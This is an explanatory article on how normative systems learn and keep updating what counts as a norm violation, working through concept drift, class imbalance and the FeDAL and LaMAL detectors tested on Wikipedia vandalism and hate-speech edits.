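# How agent systems keep learning what counts as a norm violation across different settings

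## What is a norm violation, and why must a system keep learning it?

A norm is a standard of conduct that a group expects of its members and backs with disapproval or sanctions. A norm violation is an act, or a failure to act, that the group considers a breach of one of its norms. A sanction is the visible negative response that may follow, such as a rebuke, a penalty or a ban. Online communities now leave part of the work of policing norms to software, and researchers on multi-agent systems (settings where many software agents, sometimes alongside people, act together) have long built the same function into artificial societies. A normative system monitors behavior for violations and may block, report or sanction them. Its main difficulty is that the group decides what counts as a violation, and groups differ and change their minds.

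*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated community for testing software agents, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions but no physical barrier. For example, suppose the volunteers at a software help desk all agree that questions deserve an answer within an acceptable time. Nothing stops a volunteer from answering after four days, and the late answer may even be useful, but somebody will write a curt reminder, and after several reminders the coordinator will drop the volunteer from the rota.

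Not every norm violation draws a sanction. *Norm violation in online communities* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2020) distinguishes norms from rules by how they are enforced. Authorities enforce rules, while a society may monitor its norms only informally and often lets violations pass. A late answer, for example, may violate a norm even if nobody complains.

Cheriyan and colleagues also distinguish obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Replying within an acceptable time is an obligation, so violating it is an omission. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) contrasts regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, with enforcement, which detects violations and sanctions them. A website can regiment a ban on links by refusing posts that contain them, but it cannot regiment a reply time, because it cannot make someone reply.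 Some systems intervene earlier, at the level of an agent's goals. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) describes a coding agent that checks its own goals against a privacy prohibition and rejects or revises any that would require storing what users type.

### Three tasks

Research on norm violations covers three tasks, which call for different evidence.

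The simplest task is detecting violations of a stated norm, where the system is given the norm and does not have to learn it. If a help desk's norm is "answer within 24 hours", a program can check it by subtracting one timestamp from another. Most stated norms need more judgement. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives language-model agents their norms in plain words, for instance that marketing agents must not make deceptive claims. It assumes a function V that returns 1 if a transcript of an agent's conduct violates the norms and 0 if it does not. In practice, another language model serves as V. It reads an agent's recent actions alongside the norms and scores the latest round 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a score of 1 counts as a violation.

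Now suppose the help desk's page asks for answers "in reasonable time". Members know the norm but can't say exactly how slow is too slow. The desk has a record of past answers, some of which members marked as too slow, and the system must learn from it what the community counts as a violation. Each act becomes a pair (X, y), where X is whatever the system records about the act and y is its label, 1 for a violation and 0 for regular conduct. A classifier learns to predict y from X. In *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2021) observe that members of one community interpret the same norm differently, and train a classifier on Wikipedia edits to detect those that break the norm against vandalism.

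The remaining task is to infer a norm that nobody has stated. A new volunteer notices that colleagues who answer on Sundays get a dry remark about ruining the weekend for the rest, though no page mentions Sundays. The volunteer must learn the norm from how others act and react, like the new care home worker whom Li and colleagues describe, who must pick up where to walk and when to change the television channel. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), software agents learn norms by observing experienced agents. Which task a system faces often depends on the norm's origin. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes prescriptive norms, which somebody defines and imposes as formal rules, from emergent norms, which agents converge on through imitation and social feedback.

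Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked five models about short stories on familiar norms, including queuing, knocking before entering and being punctual. In some stories a violation drew no sanction, and in others it drew gentle advice or a scolding. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96% of the questions correctly on the written versions. These norms appear many times in any model's training text, so the result leaves open whether the same models would notice the Sunday norm.

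### Why a list of rules runs out

The older way to build a normative system is to write every norm down in logic. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is obliged to pay a fee if it enters a park. Designers agreed on all the rules beforehand, and either a central monitor or the other agents applied the sanctions. This approach was attractive because it made behaviour predictable and mathematically verifiable, and it is still the right tool for park fees.

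The obvious rule for reply times is that taking more than 24 hours is a violation, but this doesn't specify whether weekend hours count when a question arrives on a Friday evening, or whether a one-line "looking into it" counts as a reply. The designer can add exceptions, but someone has to notice the need for each one and encode it by hand. Chowdhury and colleagues criticize logical approaches for requiring this work in changing, real-world settings.

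Besides being vague, norms are local, and sometimes the opposite of what an outsider would expect. Thanking someone for help is polite almost everywhere, but on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, moderators usually remove thanks, apologies and words of welcome because the site treats them as clutter that distracts from the technical content. A designer who brought a list of impolite acts from another forum would miss these violations. Much of what a group expects is also unwritten, as with the Sunday answers.

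A bot on Stack Overflow flags suspect comments using a list of text patterns and several machine-learning classifiers, and its flags give a rough measure of how much such a list can catch. Of the 55,709 flagged comments for which Cheriyan and colleagues had a working reference, only 19,872 (about 36%) matched a pattern. The patterns alone would have missed the rest. Some of those were surely false alarms, so 36% probably understates the list's value, but the bot's builders evidently did not think patterns were enough.

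Even a perfect list of violations would go out of date. *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution* (Freitas dos Santos, 2024), a doctoral thesis on norm violations in online communities, describes two ways this happens. A community may come to prohibit terms it used to accept, or it may recognise a new class of violation, such as hate speech against a new target. New members also bring new views. At the help desk, a few new volunteers from a company with a same-day policy might be enough to change what counts as a violation.

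### What "scenario" means

A scenario, in the broad sense, is a community, place or task in which somebody has to judge violations, with its own members and its own form of data. Individual works use the word more narrowly. In Freitas dos Santos's thesis and the journal article that preceded it, "multi-scenario" refers to the form of the data. The classifier receives each act either as a row in a table of features or as raw text. At the help desk, the table might hold the hours until the answer, the day of the week and the volunteer's experience, while the text would be the exchange. Fraud detection tends to work from tables and hate-speech detection from text, so a method that handles both covers more problems. But a method that is "multi-scenario" in this sense may have been applied in only one community.

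Chowdhury and colleagues use "scenario" to mean a social situation, such as waiting in a queue. Other works have comparable settings but don't call them scenarios. The settings in NormGym are places, such as a café and a clothing shop, while those of Ye and Steinhardt are tasks (marketing on social media, competition between chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake). A claim that a system "works across scenarios" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the scenarios differ in social situation, place, or task.

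### How a community's view drifts

Concept drift is the technical name for a change over time in the relation between acts and their labels, or in how often each occurs. With t for the present and u for some earlier moment, drift has taken place if

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_u(X, y)

where P(X, y) is the joint distribution, that is, how often each combination of recorded act and label turns up. Bayes' theorem ties together the parts that can move:

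p(y|X) = p(X|y) · p(y) / p(X)

Let X be the number of hours until an answer arrives, and suppose the help desk regards anything over 24 hours as too late.

- **A change in p(y), the share of violations.** In August half the volunteers are away, and late answers rise from 7% of the total to 15%. Nobody has changed their mind about what late means.
- **A change in p(X|y), what the acts in each class look like.** Volunteers install phone notifications, and punctual answers that used to take most of a day now arrive within the hour. The line is still at 24 hours.
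- **A change in p(y|X), the label that an act receives.** Members come to expect an answer on the same working day. A ten-hour answer that passed in spring draws a rebuke in autumn.

Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, reserve the term "real" drift for a change in p(y|X), because only that change moves the true boundary between the classes. They call the other two forms virtual. (Freitas dos Santos uses "virtual concept drift" to mean the appearance of a new class of violation.) After real drift, old examples carry labels that the community no longer endorses, so a common remedy is to reset the classifier and train it afresh. Old examples may still be valid after virtual drift, so adjusting the existing classifier is usually enough and avoids discarding good data. Methods for real drift also tend to need feedback on the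 classifier's verdicts, so someone at the help desk has to keep marking answers as late or acceptable.

Wang and colleagues illustrate each form as if it could occur alone, while noting that in practice they mix. Under Bayes' theorem, the forms separate cleanly only where X completely determines the label. Suppose that members judge urgent questions more severely and that the table has no column for urgency. Of the answers that members call late, 10% took between 20 and 28 hours; of the acceptable ones, 5% did. With violations at 7% of all answers, the chance that an answer in this range is a violation is 0.07 × 0.10 / (0.07 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.05), about 13%. If more urgent questions come in and raise violations to 14%, while the other two figures stay fixed, that chance rises to about 25%. So p(y|X) nearly doubles although no member has changed their opinion. A measured change in p(y|X) is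 therefore a reason to ask the community whether its view has changed, but it can also be a sign that the record leaves out relevant context.

### Rare violations and misleading accuracy

Most answers at the help desk are on time, just as most acts in most communities are regular. When one class is much rarer than the other, which is called class imbalance, accuracy (the share of cases classified correctly) is nearly useless as a measure of success. Suppose 70 of 1,000 answers are late. This 7% share is about the same as that of vandalism in the Wikipedia data that Freitas dos Santos uses. A detector that never reports anything is right 93% of the time, while one that finds most late answers but raises a fair number of false alarms can be less accurate.

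| | Never reports | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (true positives) | 0 | 56 |
| Violations missed (false negatives) | 70 | 14 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 0 | 93 |
| Regular acts passed (true negatives) | 930 | 837 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 89.3% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 38% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and the detector that flags nothing scores higher on it than the imperfect one. Recall is the share of true violations that a detector finds, which is 56 out of 70 for the imperfect one. Training makes the problem worse because most learning algorithms optimize overall accuracy, which favors the common class. Wang and colleagues report that classifiers often get close to 100% of the common class right but only 0% to 10% of the rare one. The usual countermeasures are to show the learner more copies of the rare examples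 or fewer of the common ones, or to penalize it more for missing a violation.

Recall alone is also easy to game, because a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, guards against this but depends on how common violations are. If the help desk improves until only 1% of answers are late, the same imperfect detector still has a recall of 80%, but its precision falls from 38% to about 7% because nearly all its reports are now false alarms. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend recall together with the G-mean, which does not depend on how common violations are. The G-mean is the square root of the product of the detector's success rates on violations and non-violations.

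When a concept drifts, a classifier's lifetime accuracy can hide its failure for a long time. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a classifier gets 90 of its first 100 cases right, then the concept shifts abruptly and it gets only 3 of the next 10. Its lifetime accuracy is still 85% (93 of 110), but its accuracy under the new concept is 30%. Measuring accuracy over a moving window of recent cases would expose the failure.

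### Updating a model, and what an update can destroy

A classifier trained on last year's answers must also learn from this year's. Batch learning retrains the model from scratch on the old and new data combined. This is stable, but it takes a lot of computation and requires the community to store all its data. Incremental learning updates the existing model as data arrive, either in small blocks (mini-batch learning) or one example at a time (online learning). A typical update is θ ← θ − η∇J, where θ is the model's adjustable numbers, J is its error on the new data, ∇J is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Online learning reacts soonest but is the least stable, because a single odd example can make the model less accurate.

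Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. Suppose the help desk opens a second queue for security problems, where members expect an answer within the hour, and the operators continue training the detector on that queue alone. The detector may soon flag two-hour answers in the general queue, where two hours is excellent. By contrast, when the whole desk moved to same-day answers, forgetting the old 24-hour limit was the purpose of the update. The update formula is the same in both cases, so information about whether one norm has replaced another or both now apply has to come from outside the formula.

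## How can a detector follow one community's changing view?

A detector needs feedback from members to follow real drift in a community's view. *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2022) presents a framework built around this feedback. The framework keeps retraining a group of small classifiers on the community's newest acts and gives extra weight to acts whose labels members have corrected. Freitas dos Santos later named it FeDAL (Feedback-Driven Adaptive Learning) and named a counterpart that works on raw text LaMAL (Language Model Adaptive Learning). Both were tested only on Wikipedia's ban on vandalism.

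### From a blocked edit to a training example

FeDAL represents each edit as a row of 57 features. Some describe the edit itself, such as the number of profane words or the change in the article's length. Others describe its context, such as the editor's record and the age of the page. Up to a dozen small neural networks vote on whether the edit is a violation. If most vote yes, the system rejects the edit, shows the editor which features counted against it and lets the editor object. Otherwise it publishes the edit, and other members can still complain. Corrections from the editor and from other members go into the next round of training.

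This design probably detects a community growing stricter more easily than one growing more lenient. When a community grows stricter, the edits its members now dislike are publicly visible, and somebody is likely to complain. But if it grows more lenient, the detector keeps blocking edits that members no longer mind, and perhaps only the blocked editor notices. The framework also makes the large assumption that every correction accurately reflects the community's view.

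### Training on blocks of edits

The main version of FeDAL uses mini-batch learning. It collects a block of 512 edits, trains on them and throws them away. The Wikipedia dataset has 32,439 edits, and paid crowd workers labelled 2,394 of them as vandalism, so a typical block holds 38 violations and 474 regular edits. With P for the number of violations in a block and M for the number of regular edits, the procedure is:

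1. Put the features on a common scale, using statistics from the current block only.
2. Compute the imbalance ratio, P/M. Here it is 38/474, or 0.080.
3. Compute the number of classifiers, M/P. Here it is 12, after rounding down.
4. If that number exceeds a cap, copy violations until it no longer does. The thesis sets the cap at 12, so this block needs no copies.
5. If the imbalance ratio has fallen by more than a set fraction since the last recorded value, record the new value and add classifiers to make up the difference between the new number and the old. On the first block, this step creates all 12.
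6. Copy the edits that members have corrected until they are about as numerous as the violations, and add them to the block.
7. Deal the regular edits into non-overlapping groups of size P, one for each classifier, and combine each group with all the violations and all the corrected edits.
8. Train each classifier on its own set, with 200 passes over the data.

The ensemble exists so that regular edits don't go to waste. A single classifier trained on equal numbers from both classes would use 38 regular edits and ignore the other 436. Twelve classifiers use 456 of the 474 between them, and each still trains on a balanced set. (The 2022 listing combines the sets with an intersection sign, which would leave nothing to train on. The thesis corrects it to a union.)

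If the community stops objecting to about half of what it used to call vandalism, a block will contain about 18 violations and 494 regular edits. Members would previously have called about 20 of those regular edits vandalism.

| In a block of 512 edits | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Violations (P) | 38 | 18 |
| Regular edits (M) | 474 | 494 |
| Imbalance ratio (P/M) | 0.080 | 0.036 |
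| Classifiers by the formula (M/P) | 12 | 27 |
| Violations after copying | 38 | 41 |
| Classifiers after copying | 12 | 12 |

The formula now gives 27 classifiers, more than twice the cap of 12, so FeDAL copies violations until there are 494/12, or about 41. The original paper describes this step as duplicating every violation once, which would give 36 violations and still require 13 classifiers. This is presumably why the thesis ties the number of copies to the cap. The paper's own example doesn't clarify the step, because it pairs a ratio of 0.07 with 10 classifiers and a ratio of 0.03 with 12, where the formula gives 14 and 33. Copies add no new information, so after the change all 12 classifiers depend on the same 18 examples of what the community still forbids.

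In this example, the check on the imbalance ratio does nothing to handle drift. The ratio has fallen by 55%, well past the 30% threshold that the researchers used in their online version, but the ensemble already has the 12 classifiers it needs, so the check adds none. The check is also poorly suited to detecting a change of opinion, because it measures only how common violations are. A community could start accepting 20 edits in every block that it used to condemn, and condemning 20 that it used to accept, without changing the ratio. A rise in violations wouldn't trigger the check either.

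FeDAL follows the community mainly through routine retraining and the corrected edits. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues contrast their active search for drift with a credit-card fraud detector that simply keeps updating because fraud patterns shift several times a day, but in practice the two methods are closer than this contrast suggests.

In the 2022 procedure, every classifier trains on all of those corrected edits. After the change in the example, each training set would hold 41 violations, 41 regular edits and about 40 copies of corrected edits, which now also count as regular. That makes about two regular edits for every violation, which partly undoes the balancing. The thesis version instead divides the corrected edits among the training sets along with the other regular edits. This restores the balance, but each classifier then trains on only a few corrections.

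### Training on single edits

The online version updates after every edit, so it has no block to deal into balanced sets. It balances the classes by repetition instead. For each edit it computes a rate:

R = desired share of the edit's class / actual share of that class so far

With a desired share of 50%, R is 0.50/0.074, about 6.8, for a violation and 0.50/0.926, about 0.54, for a regular edit. Each of the 12 classifiers then draws a whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean R and trains on the edit k times. The probability of drawing k is

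Pr(k) = R^k · e^(−R) / k!

A given classifier therefore skips a regular edit with probability e^(−0.54), or 58%, and trains on a violation nearly seven times on average. Each classifier draws its own numbers and so trains on a different mix of edits, which makes the voting classifiers differ somewhat from one another. When members have corrected an edit's label, every classifier trains on extra copies of that edit.

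The algorithm also has to scale features as edits arrive. It keeps a running mean for each feature, μ_t = μ_(t−1) + (v_t − μ_(t−1))/n_t, where v_t is the newest value and n_t is the number of edits so far. These estimates are less exact than statistics computed from a whole block of edits, especially early on.

The actual share of each class is also counted from the first edit, which makes the rate slow to respond. Suppose that violations make up 7.4% of the first half of the stream and 3.6% of the second. By the end they are 5.5% of all edits so far, and R for a violation is about 9, when the current share would justify 14. The algorithm thus gives violations too little weight after they become rarer. It includes a check that is meant to compensate by raising the desired share, but the published listing never stores the earlier ratio that the check needs, so the check can't take effect as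 printed.

Freitas dos Santos rebuilt the online version for the thesis, dropping the Poisson draws and estimating the class shares from a window of recent labels. A violation now updates all 12 classifiers, while a regular edit normally updates only one, in rotation. A corrected edit updates seven, the smallest majority.

### The Wikipedia experiment

No community supplied feedback for these tests, so the researchers simulated it. They split the edits into halves and trained the detector on the first half with its original labels. A clustering algorithm then sorted the second half's 1,197 vandalism edits into four groups of similar edits, and the researchers relabelled the largest group, 618 edits, as regular. Because the relabelled edits were similar, the simulated community was consistent in what it accepted.

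| Recall in the 2022 tests | Mini-batch | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism, original labels | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Regular edits, original labels | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Vandalism, after the change | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Regular edits, after the change | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Relabelled edits only | 87.1% | 92.8% |

Both versions learned the new view, but mini-batch learning lost about four points of recall on vandalism in the process, and online learning lost about eight. Online learning did better on the relabelled edits, but this is limited evidence of adaptation because its classifiers already tended to label edits "regular" before the change. That tendency makes them correct on the relabelled edits whether or not they have learned what distinguishes those edits. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues give a similar explanation. Results also became less dependable, with the standard deviation of vandalism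 recall across runs rising from about two points to six or seven.

These figures leave out precision, which fell from 41% before the change to about 20% after it. In a block of 512 edits after the change, a mini-batch detector with this recall would find about 16 of the 18 violations but would also block about 64 acceptable edits. Freitas dos Santos argues that in online communities it may matter more to stop offensive acts than to avoid mistakes about regular ones. That priority is reasonable for a system that sends suspect edits to a moderator, but much harder to accept in one that rejects them outright, as this one would.

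The thesis repeats the experiment with the revised algorithms, 555 relabelled edits and 30 runs for each method. As in 2022, mini-batch learning finds more vandalism after the change (85.4% against 80.7%), while online learning does better on the relabelled edits (92.1% against 85.4%). Before the change, however, online learning finds more vandalism than mini-batch learning (90.4% against 88.7%), the reverse of the 2022 result. The advantage of mini-batch learning on vandalism therefore seems reliable only after a change. In 2022 the online version took 10.4 seconds to train on 512 edits and the mini-batch version took 4.1, but the rebuilt online version is the faster of the two because most edits update a single classifier.

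The rerun also includes a method that keeps all past edits and retrains from scratch, giving new edits 100 times the weight of old ones. Its vandalism recall is 85.4%, the same as mini-batch learning's. But the two methods differ in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Full retraining scored 0.67 before and after the change, while mini-batch learning fell from 0.74 to 0.57 and online learning from 0.72 to 0.54. So discarding old data hurts performance in a way that recall alone doesn't show. A community with enough computing power and storage has a good reason to retrain from scratch now and then.

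With mini-batch learning and the original labels, a single network found vandalism about as well as the ensemble did. After the labels changed, the single network learned the relabelled edits but became significantly worse than the ensemble at finding the remaining vandalism, a small case of catastrophic forgetting. So with mini-batch learning, the ensemble helps mostly after the labels change. In online learning, a single network was significantly worse at finding vandalism even before the change.

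Freitas dos Santos also compared FeDAL's plain copying of violations with SMOTE, a common method that generates synthetic examples of the rare class. SMOTE did better on regular and relabelled edits after the change but worse on vandalism. It had placed some of its synthetic violations among the regular edits, in a region where the test data contained no violations.

### How realistic was the change?

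The simulated change was unusually easy to learn. According to Freitas dos Santos, 97.5% of the relabelled edits had a flag showing that the next comment concerned vandalism, and 96.7% had a flag for a reversion. A classifier could learn most of the new view by changing the weight it gives to these two flags.

Both flags also seem to record what other editors did after the edit. A system that has to accept or reject an edit when it arrives wouldn't have that information, so the recall figures probably overstate how well FeDAL would do in that role. And the flags make the experiment's premise rather odd, because the edits the imaginary community forgives are mostly ones that real Wikipedians undid and complained about.

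The experiment covers only a community that becomes more lenient, although much of this research is motivated by communities that become stricter. If a community became stricter, FeDAL would encounter violations unlike any it had trained on, and its only examples of them would come from the corrections.

Feedback was also complete from the moment of the change, with corrected labels for about 20 edits in every block. If only one blocked editor in ten objected, a block would contain two corrections and 18 similar edits that still carried the old label. FeDAL would copy each correction about 18 times to match the number of violations, so it would learn the community's new view from only two distinct edits. Freitas dos Santos proposes a future test in which only some of the affected edits change label, and also expects the method to cope with several changes in succession, but the experiments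 include only one change, which is abrupt.

RE-DI, which Freitas dos Santos and colleagues compare with their own method, keeps a buffer of past violations. It combines a long-term classifier, meant for gradual change, with newer ones that respond to sudden change. The buffer would ease the shortage of violations in each block, but if the community's view did change, some of the stored labels would be out of date.

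### Working from the text itself

A feature table can record how many profane words an edit contains, but not what the editor wrote about anyone, so LaMAL works from the text. It starts with a pre-trained language model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. It adds a small output layer that turns the model's representation of an edit into a verdict, then trains on the community's labels, which is called fine-tuning.

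The researchers tried DistilBERT, which has 66 million adjustable numbers, and RoBERTa, which has about 125 million. Each network in FeDAL has fewer than 400. Updating models as large as DistilBERT after every edit would take too long, so LaMAL trains only on blocks of edits. It drops surplus regular edits from each block instead of using an ensemble, and relies on the model's existing knowledge of language to make up for the smaller sample.

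How much to clean the text beforehand depends on the norm. For hate speech, it can help to strip out symbols and undo the disguised spellings that people use to get slurs past a filter. For a norm about writing style, the same cleaning would remove the details that show a violation.

To build a test, one of the researchers went through the vandalism and identified 639 edits containing hate speech. The test combined these with the 30,045 regular edits and left out all other vandalism. DistilBERT found 92.2% of the hate speech and RoBERTa 87.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both correctly passed more than 99% of regular edits. RoBERTa's recall varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points against DistilBERT's 4, perhaps because RoBERTa is the larger model and had so few examples to learn from.

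DistilBERT's figures imply about 590 hits and 160 false alarms over the whole dataset, a precision of about 78%. That is far higher than FeDAL's, but the two had different tasks. Hate speech is presumably easier to tell from an ordinary edit than, say, a false date is. The researchers had also corrected misspelled insults by hand, which wouldn't happen with a live detector.

A second test was to identify which of six classes of hate speech each of the 639 edits contained. LaMAL has a separate output for each class, and it copies existing examples of a class when a block has too few. The counts below add up to more than 639 because one edit can belong to several classes.

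| Class | Edits | DistilBERT recall | RoBERTa recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 233 | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| Insult and ableism | 212 | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| Swearing | 126 | 81.8% | 74.8% |
| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | 109 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Misogyny | 56 | 58.1% | 72.4% |
| Racism | 32 | 75.2% | 62.9% |

The figures for the rarest classes are not very reliable. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested on one part at a time, so each test contained only six or seven racist edits, and one more miss would lower recall by about 15 points. Misogyny is the only class on which the two models differ significantly (p = 0.04), but with six comparisons at the 5% level, there is about a one in four chance of getting at least one such result by luck. Since the test contained no regular edits, it doesn't measure how often either model would find misogyny or racism in a harmless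 edit.

None of the LaMAL tests includes a change of view, because the researchers had too few hate-speech edits to simulate one. LaMAL also has a fixed set of outputs, so it cannot take on a new class when a community begins to recognise one. (CAL, the third framework in the thesis, adds a small separate network for each new class.)

Both language models date from 2019, and current ones are far larger and can follow written instructions. The judge that Ye and Steinhardt use, for instance, is given the norms in plain words, so a community could change the judge's verdicts by rewriting a norm, without any retraining. When members can't put a change into words, as with the help desk's "reasonable time", someone would still have to give the detector corrected examples.

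## Who says that an act is a violation, and how reliable is that evidence?

The recall figures from the Wikipedia experiments compare a detector's output with labels, so they can't be more reliable than the labels. Besides paid annotators, a system can learn from members' corrections, other agents' reports, or records of whether it met its goals. All of these are substitutes for the group's own view. An annotator gives an outsider's reading of the norm, and a correction shows that somebody objected to a verdict. A report shows that one agent chose to accuse another, and a record of goals shows only the outcome.

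### Paid annotators

For each edit in the Wikipedia dataset, at least three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether it was vandalism. Asking several people protects against carelessness. If each worker matches the community's view 90% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%.

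Even that error rate matters when violations are rare. Among 1,000 edits with 70 violations, the majority would correctly label about 68 of the violations but would also label about 26 of the 930 regular edits as vandalism. More than a quarter of the edits labeled as vandalism would then be regular edits, and a detector that correctly passed them would have a lower measured recall.

Extra annotators don't help when they all share the same misunderstanding. Outsiders would probably call a thank-you comment on Stack Overflow polite, whether there were three of them or thirty, even though the site discourages such comments. Outsiders' labels are therefore most reliable for norms that most people share, which probably include much of the ban on vandalism.

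Only one person, Freitas dos Santos, annotated the six classes of hate speech. Without a second set of labels, nobody can tell how often another careful reader would have disagreed with him, for instance about the line between swearing and insult. The recall figures for these classes therefore measure how well a model reproduces his labels.

### Corrections, and the acts that members never see

Corrections come only from community members who saw the act and cared enough to respond. A blocked vandal can object as easily as an editor with a fair complaint, and a determined faction can correct more edits than everyone else combined. The Wikipedia experiments used simulated corrections, which don't test how FeDAL would perform with such feedback.

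Blocking edits also removes evidence of what members would accept. Suppose a detector rejects 100 edits a week, and members would now accept 30 of them but never see them. If the system treats the members' silence as agreement and labels all 100 edits as violations, the next round of training will treat the detector's own decisions as the community's view. This reinforces the outdated standard, so the detector rejects more edits of the same kind and again hides them from anyone who might disagree. Its precision will still look excellent because it is calculated from these labels.

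The system could break this loop by showing members ten of the 100 rejected edits, chosen at random. On average they would clear three, which suggests about 30 of the 100 rejections were mistaken. One week's sample is small, so this estimate could easily be off by 14 either way, but after four weeks the typical error falls to about seven. In training, each sampled edit should count ten times because it represents ten rejected edits.

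Publishing the sample exposes the whole community to about seven real violations a week. That may be acceptable for misplaced jokes, but for hate speech it would be better to send the sample to a few volunteer reviewers. Their views may differ from those of the wider membership.

Appeals take less work than sampling and correct individual mistakes, but they don't reliably show how many mistakes there are. If 30 editors are wrongly blocked each week and one in ten appeals, only three of those mistakes are reported. Newcomers may leave without appealing. Someone other than the blocked editor also has to decide each appeal, since people who did vandalize pages will appeal too. A community could use sampling to estimate the error rate and appeals to give individuals a remedy.

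### How a system can show its reasons

An editor can argue an appeal better if the system shows which parts of an act most influenced the detector's output. Freitas dos Santos uses two algorithms that give each part a relevance score, which measures how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. FeDAL uses LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), and the two text-based frameworks, LaMAL and CAL, use Integrated Gradients.

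LIME makes many altered copies of an act, collects the detector's score for each, and fits a simple model that imitates the detector on acts like the original. The explanation is the model

ξ(x) = argmin_{g ∈ G} [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

x is the act, f is the detector and G is a family of models simple enough for people to read, such as linear formulas. π_x gives more weight to copies that closely resemble x. L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on the weighted copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses.

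For example, somebody adds "The bridge opened in 1932!!!" to an article without citing a source. With just two features, the exclamation marks and the missing source, there are four versions to consider:

| Version of the edit | Detector's score for vandalism | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.8 | 1 |
| Without the exclamation marks | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| With a source | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With both changes | 0.3 | 0.25 |

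No linear formula fits all four scores exactly. The linear formula with the smallest weighted squared error gives the exclamation marks a relevance of 0.33 and the missing source 0.23. Removing the exclamation marks lowers the score by 0.4 if the source is still missing, but by only 0.2 if there is a source. LIME's value of 0.33 is closer to 0.4 because LIME gives more weight to versions that resemble the real edit. In practice, LIME generates these versions at random, so two runs on the same edit can give slightly different relevance values.

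Integrated Gradients starts from an empty text and moves towards the real one in small steps, measuring at each step how strongly the model's score responds to each word. The relevance of word i is

r(x_i) = (x_i − x̄_i) · (1/m) · Σ_{k=1..m} ∂M(x̄ + (k/m)(x − x̄)) / ∂x_i

where M is the model's score, x is the text, x̄ is a baseline of zeros and m is the number of steps, usually between 20 and 300.

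For example, someone might post "Thanks, that worked" on a site that treats thanks as clutter. A real model represents each word by a long list of numbers, but this example uses one number per word, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Suppose the model's score is M = 0.5t + 0.4tw, where t stands for "thanks" and w for "worked". The score changes with t at a rate of 0.5 + 0.4w and with w at a rate of 0.4t. As t and w rise together from 0 to 1, these rates average 0.7 and 0.2, so "thanks" gets a relevance of 0.7, "worked" gets 0.2, and "that" gets 0. These add up to 0.9, the difference between the score of the full comment and the score with no words. With only 20 steps, the formula gives 0.71 and 0.21, and more steps bring it closer to the exact values.

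LIME needs only the detector's outputs, so it can explain a vote among a dozen networks, while Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's internal calculations. Both show which features the detector relied on, but those features may be poor evidence of a violation. An editor who learns that exclamation marks counted heavily against the bridge edit can see that the detector is classifying enthusiasm as vandalism. In these frameworks, though, the editor can only correct the verdict on that edit, so the detector needs further corrected examples to learn to ignore exclamation marks.

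The system can also add up each word's scores over the whole training set to list the words that matter most, and Freitas dos Santos uses such lists to compare communities. The summing favours common words, so a word that scores 0.1 in each of 50 edits ranks above one that scores 0.9 in each of five.

### Do explanations change people's judgements?

Freitas dos Santos tested this with 114 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform for research. He randomly assigned them to three groups of 38. One group saw each sentence with the relevant words highlighted, another saw a list of the words with the highest summed scores, and the third saw both. Everyone read the same 20 sentences, ten classified as misogyny and ten as racism, and rated their agreement with each classification on a seven-point scale. They gave one rating before seeing the explanation and another immediately after,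 which produced 4,560 ratings.

He analysed the ratings with a generalized additive model, a kind of regression that can also fit curved relationships:

rating = β₀ + β₁ · layout + β₂ · gender + β₃ · ethnicity + participant effect + sentence effect

The participant effect allows for people who rate everything severely, and the sentence effect for sentences that are more blatant than others.

No layout significantly changed the ratings. On the model's scale, the estimated shift was −0.22 for highlighted words (p = 0.72), −0.02 for the list (p = 0.98) and −0.02 for the combination (p = 0.98). The three layouts didn't differ significantly from one another, and neither gender nor ethnicity had a significant effect. Differences between participants and between sentences accounted for much of the variation.

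This is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it may seem. Freitas dos Santos chose the group size to detect a large effect, 0.84 standard deviations. The analysis of each layout also probably treated a sentence with an explanation and the same sentence without one as two unrelated sentences. Its sentence effect has about 37 effective degrees of freedom, which is impossible with only 20 sentences. This mistake would lose the precision gained by asking everyone twice and explain the large standard errors, about 0.6 for each layout. For highlighted words, the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.5 to 1.0, so a moderate shift in either direction remains possible.

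Explanations could also add little for these sentences. In their comments, participants said they relied on their own idea of hate speech, and the highlighted words were often ones they had already noticed. An explanation should matter most when the detector is wrong, but here the detector and the participants mostly agreed.

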